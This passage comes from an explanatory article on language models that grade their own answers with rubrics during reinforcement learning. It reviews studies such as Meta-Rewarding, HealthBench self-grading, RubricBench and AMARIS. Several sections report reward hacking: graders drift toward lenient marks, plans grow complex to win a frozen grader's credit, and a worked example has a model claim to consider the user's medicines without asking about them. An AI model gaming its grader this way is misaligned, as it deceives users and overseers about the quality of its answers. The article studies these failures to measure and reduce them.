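4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trains the model to prefer the first.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

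Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The two scores affect the loss only by determining which answer counts as better.

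Under the grading instructions, a response earned one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before the model had seen any grading examples, its marks under these instructions agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 26.6% under instructions that described five levels of overall quality. This gap is weaker evidence for explicit criteria than it looks, because the two sets of instructions also differed in wording, and many tied marks probably explain why the second figure is so far below 50%.

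The next table shows how the model changed. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo to produce the win rates.

| Stage | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-graded round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two self-graded rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

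The answers more than doubled in length, and graders tend to favour long answers, so the win rates probably overstate the improvement. But the researchers also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison. The examples selected with human rankings produced most of the improvement in grading, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Self-training added another three percentage points.

Maths improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K even fell, from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-graded rounds. Yuan and colleagues think their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, which fits the account of self-training as sharpening. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weak results in maths by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

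### The drift towards high scores

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train the grader as well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, it then compared the gradings in pairs and chose the one in each pair that it judged to apply the rubric more accurately. DPO trained the model on its preferred answers and gradings. To keep answers from growing longer, the program chose as the preferred answer the shortest of those scoring near the top.

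Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without training the grader reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on that training.

Training the grader also made it much more lenient. When two gradings of the same answer gave different marks, the model initially chose the higher mark in 63% of cases. After one round of training on such choices, it did so in 98%. Over two rounds, the average mark it gave to the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, so better answers can't explain the rise.

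Because the scale ends at 5, rising marks bunch together near the top, and the grader has less room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. If every mark had risen by the same amount, the order of the answers would have stayed the same and DPO would have worked as before. The researchers trained the grader only in the first two rounds, and its improved agreement with human rankings did not last through the later ones. The five criteria gave little protection against leniency because they don't define how good an answer must be to count as "useful" or "clear".

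### Kimi K2

Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, combines self-grading with a check on the grader. For tasks such as writing, where no program can verify the result, K2 compares its own answers in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics apply to all prompts, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and others, written by people, cover particular kinds of instruction. K2 can weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgement, so they only partly determine its verdict.

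K2 also trains on tasks with checkable results, such as maths and competition programming. According to Kimi's announcement, these results continually update the grader so that its accuracy keeps up with the model's latest answers. Meta-Rewarding had no outside signal like this, because the model itself decided which of its gradings were better. K2's approach depends on whether learning to recognise a correct program also helps a model judge a research report, and the announcement includes no measurement of that.

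### Training on physicians' criteria

Ye and colleagues used much more specific criteria. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations, each with about 11 criteria from physicians, and tested it on the 1,000 hard ones. In each training step:

1. The program makes a copy of the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and picks 32 conversations.
2. The copy writes four answers to each conversation without seeing the criteria.
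3. The same copy receives the criteria and judges each answer on each criterion separately, with HealthBench's grading instructions.
4. The program converts the verdicts into rewards, and GRPO updates the model.

The updated model is both writer and grader in the next step. The reward for an answer is its HealthBench score, limited to between 0 and 1:

$$S = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_i p_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

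where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if $\pi_{\text{old}}$ decides that the criterion applies and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Each step required about 1,400 verdicts, and the full run of ten passes through the data required about 1.8 million. Physicians could write the criteria once, but they could not have supplied that many verdicts. Grading with the current model also avoided running a separate grader, which would have doubled the number of processors needed, and each step took 25–35% less time.

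Qwen3-32B was a lenient grader from the start, giving its own answers 0.288 where GPT-4.1 gave them 0.147. GRPO compares only the four answers to the same prompt, so leniency that raises all four scores equally cancels out, but errors that affect only some of the answers distort training.

Ye and colleagues also trained a model with the original Qwen3-32B as a fixed grader, to test whether the grader should change during training. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers in this table except possibly GPT-5's, whose score was published by OpenAI. The grading temperature controls how random the grader's output is during training.

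| Model | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with the original model as grader | 0.446 |
| Trained with the current model as grader, temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Trained with the current model as grader, temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |

The gains remained under a stronger grader, so they weren't only due to Qwen grading itself too generously. With a fixed grader, the model still achieved 0.299 of the 0.353 improvement. Updating the grader added between 0.040 and 0.054. Some of this additional gain may be chance, because changing the temperature moved the final score by 0.014 even though it had almost no effect on the accuracy of Qwen's verdicts.

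A higher score than GPT-5's on this benchmark is weak evidence that Qwen gives better medical advice in general. Qwen had trained on thousands of conversations from the same benchmark, with criteria in the same style, and OpenAI has not reported training GPT-5 that way.

### Did the grader improve?

Ye and colleagues describe a virtuous cycle in which training improves the grader and the better grader then improves training. After training with the fixed grader, the model's grading improved only slightly, with its macro F1 against physicians' verdicts rising from 0.670 to 0.675, compared with 0.709 for GPT-4.1. In the runs where the model graded itself, its macro F1 rose and fell with the length of its answers but did not decline overall.

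Ye and colleagues also tried to improve the grader directly, using 1,000 verdicts from GPT-4.1. Training on these alone raised Qwen3-32B's macro F1 to 0.684, but mixing them into the main training lowered its score on the hard conversations. The smaller Qwen3-8B did benefit. Its score rose from 0.354 to 0.380 under Qwen3-32B's grading, although its training broke down into repetitive output after about 600 steps. Ye and colleagues suggest that the larger model already graded well enough and that the extra task interfered with the main one. If so, better grading is unlikely to be the main reason updating the grader helped.

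Shan and Shao warn that criteria can drift when a method updates them along with the model. Here the physicians' criteria stayed fixed, so only the model's interpretation of them could change. This may be why the grader held up better than in Meta-Rewarding, since whether an answer names a country is much less open to interpretation than whether it is "insightful".

### Longer answers

The model's answers grew until they reached the 6,144-token limit after 700 to 800 steps. Its score kept rising after that, so length alone does not explain the gains. Completeness and context awareness improved most, but communication quality fell.

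Two of the published answers illustrate both changes. A user with no doctor nearby asked in French how often a tetanus booster is needed and whether theirs could wait. The original model gave a four-part answer and lost 6 points for stating a rule about injuries without saying which country it applied to. The trained model avoided that penalty and earned 8 points for clarifying where the user was, which gave it 8 out of 8 on the three criteria listed. Its answer had 15 numbered sections, several of which repeated the same advice.

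Another user typed a few words in Italian about how ultrasound scans and hormones for IVF differ between Italy and the United States. The trained model's answer had 11 numbered sections, a summary table and a list of frequently asked questions. It lost 5 points for the wide table and, like the original answer, missed the main accuracy criterion, which was to explain that the treatments are broadly similar in the two countries.

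The result depended partly on the physicians' criteria. When Ye and colleagues used 4,000 synthetic conversations and rubrics instead, self-grading still improved the model, but by less than training with a fixed grader on the physicians' data.

### Research plans and hidden criteria

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied self-grading to research planning, a task with no answer key. The criteria came from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick, another open model from Meta, read each paper and wrote a research goal, a list of 15 requirements for a good plan and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the list to ten and chose the best example from each paper. The machine-learning training set contained 6,872 goals.

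One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeated requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others were implicit, such as exploring many ways to use a tool and stopping the revisions once it is clear from successive versions that no more are needed. The writer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, received only the goal. The grader, a frozen copy of the same model, also received the criteria and the reference solution.

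For each criterion, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven general guidelines. These cover matters such as specific detail, overlooked flaws, justification and cost. The plan earns credit for the criterion only if the grader finds no violations. Goel and colleagues had to tell the grader to list the plan's weaknesses first, because it was otherwise too lenient. The reward is

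$$R = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{total criteria}} - \mathbf{1}[\text{format violation}]$$

A plan loses a full point if it exceeds 750 words or lacks the required tags. The reasoning the model does before writing the plan has no length limit.

The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, which took 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of assessments and gave its plans an average mark of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

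| Question | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is stronger evidence of real improvement than a benchmark score, though nobody carried out the plans. It also confirms a weakness in the grader. During training, the frozen copy's marks for cost and effort kept improving while Claude Sonnet 4's got worse, and the experts' judgments agreed with Claude's. Training had made the plans more complicated, and the frozen copy had rewarded the added complexity.

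The overall self-grades kept rising, but after about step 120 they also stopped matching Claude's, and later plans included unnecessary details. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. A frozen grader avoids the drift seen in Meta-Rewarding, but the writer can still learn to exploit the grader's errors. The researchers needed a stronger model to detect this, and they acknowledge that a developer training the strongest model available would need human experts instead.

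### Transfer to other graders

Goel and colleagues also trained separate models for medicine and for a mix of quantitative fields such as physics and economics. When GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded plans with the criteria, scores were 12–22% higher in relative terms after training. Results were more mixed when the same three graders compared the plans directly, with instructions similar to the experts'. The table shows how often each grader preferred the trained model's plan.

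| Training field | GPT-5 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Mixed quantitative fields | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Claude chose the original model's plans in about 70% of comparisons outside machine learning. This may be weak evidence against improvement, since Claude agreed with the majority of experts on only 50% of the machine-learning plans, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5. But no experts assessed the plans outside machine learning, so the evidence of improvement there comes mainly from graders that used the same kind of criteria as the training.

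In another experiment, the researchers measured how much the criteria contributed. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with the 30-billion-parameter model as its grader, and Claude graded the plans.

| Information given to the grader in training | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| No training | 12.0% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Criteria for each goal only | 19.8% |
| Both | 29.7% |

About half of the gain disappeared when the grader lacked the criteria for each goal. Claude used both kinds of criteria for this test, which favours the model trained on both. However, models that compared the plans without the specific criteria still chose that model's plans over those of the model trained with general guidelines in 63.4% of cases. Specific criteria seem to help, but, as with MuSeR, the gain could come from the information in them rather than from dividing it into separate criteria.

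### What the grader knows and the writer doesn't

Goel and colleagues call the criteria privileged information because the grader has them and the writer does not. The two can therefore differ in what they can do even when their parameters are identical. For example, a physician's criterion about other medicines can help a model find a problem in its own answer that it missed when writing.

Hiding the criteria from the writer is just as important. If the writer saw them, it could copy them into the answer, as models probably did in some of the RefineBench tests, and would then need a rubric for every future prompt. With the criteria hidden, it can earn the reward only by anticipating what a physician or researcher would require, as it must for real users.

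Privileged information helps most when the criterion contains everything the grader needs. The three stronger graders agreed fairly well on whether a plan covered everything a criterion asked for, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between about 0.57 and 0.63. For overlooked flaws and well-justified reasoning, kappa was below 0.35. Similarly, the criterion "cost efficient" specifies what to look for but not what a simpler plan would be, so the grader still has to supply that expertise.

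The answers the writer already produces also limit what it can learn. Suppose one in 100 of its answers includes a question about other medicines. A group of four answers then has only a 4% chance of including the question. In the other 96%, all four answers fail the criterion and training has nothing to reinforce. Ten passes through the data raise the chance of at least one success on that prompt to 33%, and similar prompts provide more opportunities. If the question never appears, the criterion has no effect, however accurate the grader is.

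Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may mostly elicit abilities the model already had. The results of their medical model support this. It scored a relative 15% higher than the original model on machine-learning goals, and on the mixed quantitative goals it outperformed even the model trained on those fields. It can't have learned much about economics from medical papers, so it probably learned general habits of planning.

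"Self-improvement" fairly describes the grading in these experiments, because no person or stronger model scored the answers used for training. It describes the quality criteria less well, because Ye and colleagues took theirs from physicians and Goel and colleagues took theirs from scientists' papers. Goel and colleagues also used two other models to extract and filter the criteria, and one of those models helped decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues came closer to a model improving by its own standards, although examples selected with human rankings accounted for most of the improvement in their grader.

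## Criteria written by people and criteria written by the model

Many questions come without criteria from physicians or published papers. A model that grades its own answers to these questions has to write the criteria itself, and it may leave out the same requirements that it misses when answering.

### RubricBench

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's own criteria fall short of human ones. They collected 1,147 prompts, each with two answers and a human choice between them. They chose pairs that are hard to judge, for instance because the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators then wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most lists have four to six criteria, including some that the user never stated, such as rest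 breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

Each grader judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often it chose the better answer.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
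| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven graders tested did better with the human rubric than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. Without a rubric, some graders did worse than guessing because the pairs were chosen to mislead, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. Still, these models could apply good criteria that they had failed to write. This fits RefineBench, where models improved their answers far more when shown the criteria than when they revised unaided.

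Having the model write more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own full rubric and 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human-written criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria from every method matched no human one. The method that recovered the most starts from broad criteria that people have curated, and the next best recovered 47.5%. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, but it takes weight in the score away from more important ones.

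In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB and handles "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric requires the answer to acknowledge this, state which cases it covers and implement those. The model's rubric requires particular libraries and full coverage. It therefore favours a partial converter falsely presented as complete over an answer that states its limits.

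Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric only checks the arithmetic and so rewards an answer that assumes 3%. Assuming a rate is the same kind of fault as recommending ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. A model that tends to guess would learn to guess more often if it trained on such a rubric.

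### Medical criteria

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. About 56% of the physicians' criteria had no close match in the model's list, and about 56% of the model's criteria had no close match in the physicians'. The exact shares mean little, because with a looser definition of a match, the share of the model's criteria that are unmatched drops to 9%.

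In one example, someone in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria reward explaining that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer, and penalise recommending manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform on themselves. The model's ten criteria are more general, and five of them have the wrong sign. One, for instance, is worth −5 points, so under HealthBench's scoring a careful answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" loses 5 points.

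An answer that meets all ten criteria would score (17 − 17)/17, or zero. One that meets the five positive criteria but also gives all the dangerous advice would get full marks. Errors like this may explain why a set of human-written answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics but 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

Dhole and Agichtein then showed the model the physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar conversations. The share of missed criteria fell to 41%, and in the better of two versions the average score rose to 0.408. The rank correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Rubrics from 20 random conversations raised the correlation only to 0.47, so the model seems to have learned more than the format. With the similar rubrics, the model also wrote more criteria that repeated each other.

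### Criteria that separate close answers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models write poor criteria because the criteria describe good answers in general, while a grader needs to know what separates two similar answers. Both answers may often be clear and complete, for example. Dhole and Agichtein saw this problem with HealthBench's broad facets, which graders often marked as satisfied by both good and bad answers.

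The method of Sun and colleagues learns criteria from 36,591 examples in HelpSteer3, a collection of human choices between two answers. GPT-OSS-120B looks at a preferred answer and a rejected one and proposes criteria that distinguish them. These go into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. To compare answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$, the method calculates

$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, a, b)$$

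Here $z_i$ is the grader's comparison of the two answers on criterion $i$, from −1.25 to 1.25. The weight $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to this prompt. If $F$ is positive, $a$ wins. Training adjusts $w$ and $\alpha$ so that the answers people preferred tend to win. If two replies about ibuprofen are equally clear but only one asks about other medicines, $z$ is near zero for clarity, and the criterion for asking about other medicines determines the result.

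The method then finds the pairs that $F$ gets wrong or barely gets right. For each of these, GPT-OSS-120B writes another plausible but worse answer, and the new comparisons yield further criteria. The name comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which the examples closest to the boundary determine its position. For a new prompt, the grader uses the six criteria with the highest combined weight.

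On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the human rubrics. Much of the gain from the learned criteria came from weighting them differently, since accuracy was only 64.3% when the six selected criteria counted equally.

This result probably overstates how well the method works in general. RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, and although Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, the bank may still reflect the same annotators' preferences. Across three other benchmarks, the learned criteria averaged 87.2%, almost the same as the 87.0% that GPT-OSS-120B achieved without a rubric. GPT-OSS-120B's average fell to 78.5% when it used its own rubrics.

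Sun and colleagues also repeated the RubricBench comparison with five graders, which scored an average of 57.3% with their own rubrics and 57.4% without any. This second study also found an advantage for human criteria on these difficult pairs, but it did not reproduce the smaller advantage of self-written criteria over none.

### Criteria from research

A model can also look up what a good answer requires. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DR-Rubric, a method in which a model searches external sources over several rounds for relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes, then turns what it finds into yes-or-no criteria. This can in principle expose gaps in the model's knowledge. For the ibuprofen question, a search could find the interaction with blood thinners even if the model had never learned about it.

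Mei and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts, changing only the source of the criteria. In the self-written version, the model researched and wrote its own criteria, trained on them, and repeated the process. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test research answers, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Source of criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | MMLU-Pro |
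|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 39.4 | 73.8 |
| The training sets' own rubrics | 73.2 | 42.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 74.8 |
| The model itself, round 1 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 77.5 |
| The model itself, round 2 | 72.4 | 38.3 | 74.3 |
| The model itself, round 3 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 78.0 |

The self-written criteria produced the best exam results but hardly changed the score on DeepResearchBench, where GPT-5's criteria added 3.6 points. When Mei and colleagues restarted from the original model and used only the third round's criteria, the results were nearly the same as after three rounds of training, so the changes between rounds seem to come from the criteria and not from the extra training. All the model-written criteria in this comparison were written after a search, so the comparison doesn't show how much the search contributed.

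More rounds were harmful. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. A warning sign appeared in the third round, when the share of rewards at or near the ends of the scale rose from 5% to 20%.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of what research adds, though it covers finance and did not use the criteria for training. GPT-5.6 Sol researches the figures that a correct answer should contain, and Claude Opus 5 checks the sources and repeats the calculations. Both models follow general guidance from experts. On three benchmarks, the resulting rubrics included 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria with the same expected value, compared with 33% to 46% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rubric in a single call.

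Even the simpler methods covered 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria when the expected value didn't have to match. The models often correctly identified what a financial answer should report but not the correct figure. In a blind comparison on 45 questions, three analysts each preferred the researched rubrics to the experts' originals, so human criteria aren't always the best available.

### Why fixed criteria wear out

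Even a good rubric can become less useful as the model improves, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If each answer meets a criterion with probability $p$, the chance that a group of four answers differs on it is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

This is 88% when half of the answers meet the criterion, 34% when nine in ten do, and 4% when 99 in 100 do. Once every answer meets the criterion, it is saturated, meaning it no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

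As criteria saturate, the few that still vary gain influence, because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose three answers score 1.0 and the fourth scores 0.9 because it misses one minor criterion. The advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the fourth had scored zero. A trivial criterion or a single grading error can therefore determine the whole update for that prompt.

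Saturated criteria can be replaced with new ones on which the answers still differ. The new criteria also have to track quality, because answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, such as whether they use numbered lists.

### Self-evolving rubrics

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, test for both. They train a single model to solve maths problems and to write criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. The model attempts each problem several times and proposes criteria after reading its attempts. A separate verifier, which stays fixed during training, decides which attempts meet them. A criterion is valid only if

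$$\text{corr}(v_k, z) > 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{std}(v_k) > 0$$

where $v_k$ records which attempts meet criterion $k$ and $z$ records which attempts reached the correct answer. The first test requires a link with correctness, and the second requires the attempts to differ.

Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. "Checks the result by substitution" is true of three correct attempts and one wrong one, so its correlation with correctness is 0.5 and it passes. "Uses numbered steps" is true of two correct and two wrong attempts, so its correlation is zero. "States what the problem asks for" is true of all eight, so it fails the second test.

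The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, and it can earn up to 1 more by meeting the valid criteria. When it writes criteria, its reward depends on the share that are valid. This reward discourages criteria that every attempt already meets.

The method raised average accuracy across seven tests by 1.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 0.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The larger model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 34.8% to 37.5%, but its score on a set of medical questions fell from 38.3% to 36.5%. The average gains are small, and the method also takes more training time.

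The criteria improved during training. Their average correlation with correctness rose, and they became harder to satisfy. When Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for writing valid criteria, the correlation stayed flat and the model met its criteria more and more easily, as one would expect from saturation.

In another experiment, the model received rewards only for meeting its criteria, not for correct answers. It still improved, whereas random rewards did not help. The experiment still relied on an answer key, though, because the validity test used one to choose the criteria.

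The correlation test is also fairly weak. With 16 attempts, a criterion unrelated to correctness would pass by chance roughly a fifth of the time. A real correlation can also mislead. Short attempts may be correct more often because the model loses track of its reasoning in long ones, and rewarding brevity could then discourage the extra work that a hard problem needs. Most importantly, the test requires problems with known answers. Sheng and colleagues have not tried the method on open-ended questions, where models need criteria most.

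### Updating criteria during training

On open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, the answers a model writes during training can show what a rubric lacks. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of these answers as training proceeds and derives new criteria from the differences. The new criteria are meant to cover errors that the original rubric left out and good qualities that appear only later in training. Models trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher than models trained on human-written rubrics alone, on tests that included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

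A method that looks only at current answers can undo an earlier change because it has no record of why the change was made. AMARIS, a system by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), therefore keeps a record of the whole training run. At each step, one model diagnoses problems in the answers, including signs of reward hacking. GPT-5.1 then looks up recent summaries and similar past problems, and uses them to correct a criterion that the model being trained is exploiting, raise the standard when criteria are saturated, or leave the rubric unchanged.

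Wu and colleagues also tested whether the criteria need to change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four kinds of rubric, each shared by all the prompts in a subject.

| Criteria used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.0 | 22.7 | 45.2 |
| Initial criteria, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Updated without the record | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
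| Final AMARIS criteria, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Updated with the record | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Training with AMARIS's final criteria fixed from the start worked almost as well as updating the criteria throughout. The differences of 0 to 0.4 points are too small to be reliable. AMARIS therefore seems to help mainly by finding better criteria. Saturation was a minor problem over these 400 training steps, but it could matter more in longer runs or with rubrics that start out too easy.

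### What still comes from outside the model

All these methods can produce new criteria without a person writing them for each prompt, but they still depend on information from outside the model being trained.

| Method | Writer of the criteria | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|
| RubricRAG | Qwen3-14B | Physicians' rubrics for similar questions |
| Support Vector Rubrics | GPT-OSS-120B | Human choices between answers |
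| DR-Rubric, self-written rounds | The model being trained | Search results, and a larger model's examples of how to search |
| Self-evolving rubrics | The model being trained | Correct answers, a separate verifier and a stronger model's examples |
| AMARIS | GPT-5.1 | Judgements by two stronger models, sometimes with correct answers |

Online elicitation also depends on an outside signal if it starts from human-written rubrics. AMARIS runs automatically, but it is better described as teaching by stronger models than as self-improvement. The self-written rounds of DR-Rubric and the self-evolving rubrics come closest to self-improvement, because the model trains on criteria it wrote itself.

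These two methods suit different questions. An answer key can show which of a model's criteria are useful, but it can't supply a medical fact the model has never learned. A conversation about ibuprofen also has no answer key. A search can supply the fact, but the model still has to identify it as relevant and turn it into a criterion.

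## Grading errors that training exploits

Even a good criterion helps only if the grader applies it correctly. All graders make mistakes, and when a grader occasionally rewards a bad answer, reinforcement learning can train the model to give that kind of answer regularly.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the ibuprofen question. The rubric is worth 2.9 points, including 1.0 for asking about other medicines and 0.3 for advising the user to take the drug with food. In one answer, the model writes that its advice "takes your other medicines into account" without asking about them, and the grader wrongly awards the 1.0 for asking.

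| Answer | Correct points | Advantage | Points after the mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about medicines, omits food | 2.6 | +1.63 | 2.6 | +1.00 |
| Doesn't ask | 1.9 | −0.27 | 1.9 | −1.00 |
| Doesn't ask | 1.9 | −0.27 | 1.9 | −1.00 |
| Only claims to consider medicines, omits food | 1.6 | −1.09 | 2.6 | +1.00 |

The mistake moves the worst answer into a tie for the best, so training makes the empty sentence more likely instead of less likely.

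If a grader regularly accepts an empty sentence, the model learns to write it more often, and the grader then rewards it more often. Random mistakes would favour different answers each time and mostly cancel out over many updates. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that fixed rubrics make consistent mistakes worse, because the same criteria apply at every step and generic ones recur across prompts. For example, a model that starts every answer with a tidy bulleted summary could get credit for good organisation each time, whatever the answer contains.

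### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress comes from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but played no part in training. On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority 82.9% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B's matched 92.1% of the time.

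Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the training grader credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if every panel member rejects that credit. Suppose the model newly gets credit for asking about medicines (weight 1.0), the dose (0.7) and the food advice (0.3). If every panel member rejects only the credit for asking about medicines, the exploitation rate is the rejected weight divided by the newly credited weight, 1.0 / 2.0, or 50%. If one member accepts that credit, the rate is zero.

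| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate covers only criteria that newly received credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of all credit was false. The rate could also rise because the model runs out of real improvements, which leaves mistakes as a larger share of the new credit. But the panel's scores levelled off while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, as one would expect from reward hacking. Larger models had the same problem. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers from Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

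On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316. The weak grader was therefore still useful for the first 200 steps, and the later decline erased only part of the gain.

The panel also makes mistakes. In a separate test against medical and science experts, its unanimous rejections had a macro F1 of about 0.80, the same as GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's errors. GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.75, which means the weak grader also does worse than the strong one when compared with experts, though the gap looks smaller.

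### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to diagnose 53,447 cases of false credit and a smaller model to sort them into three groups. The examples here are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives a dose and a maximum length of treatment | "Take 400 mg up to three times a day." |
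| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why blood thinners are a risk | "Don't combine ibuprofen with blood thinners." |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Warns of stomach bleeding | "Ibuprofen can upset your stomach." |

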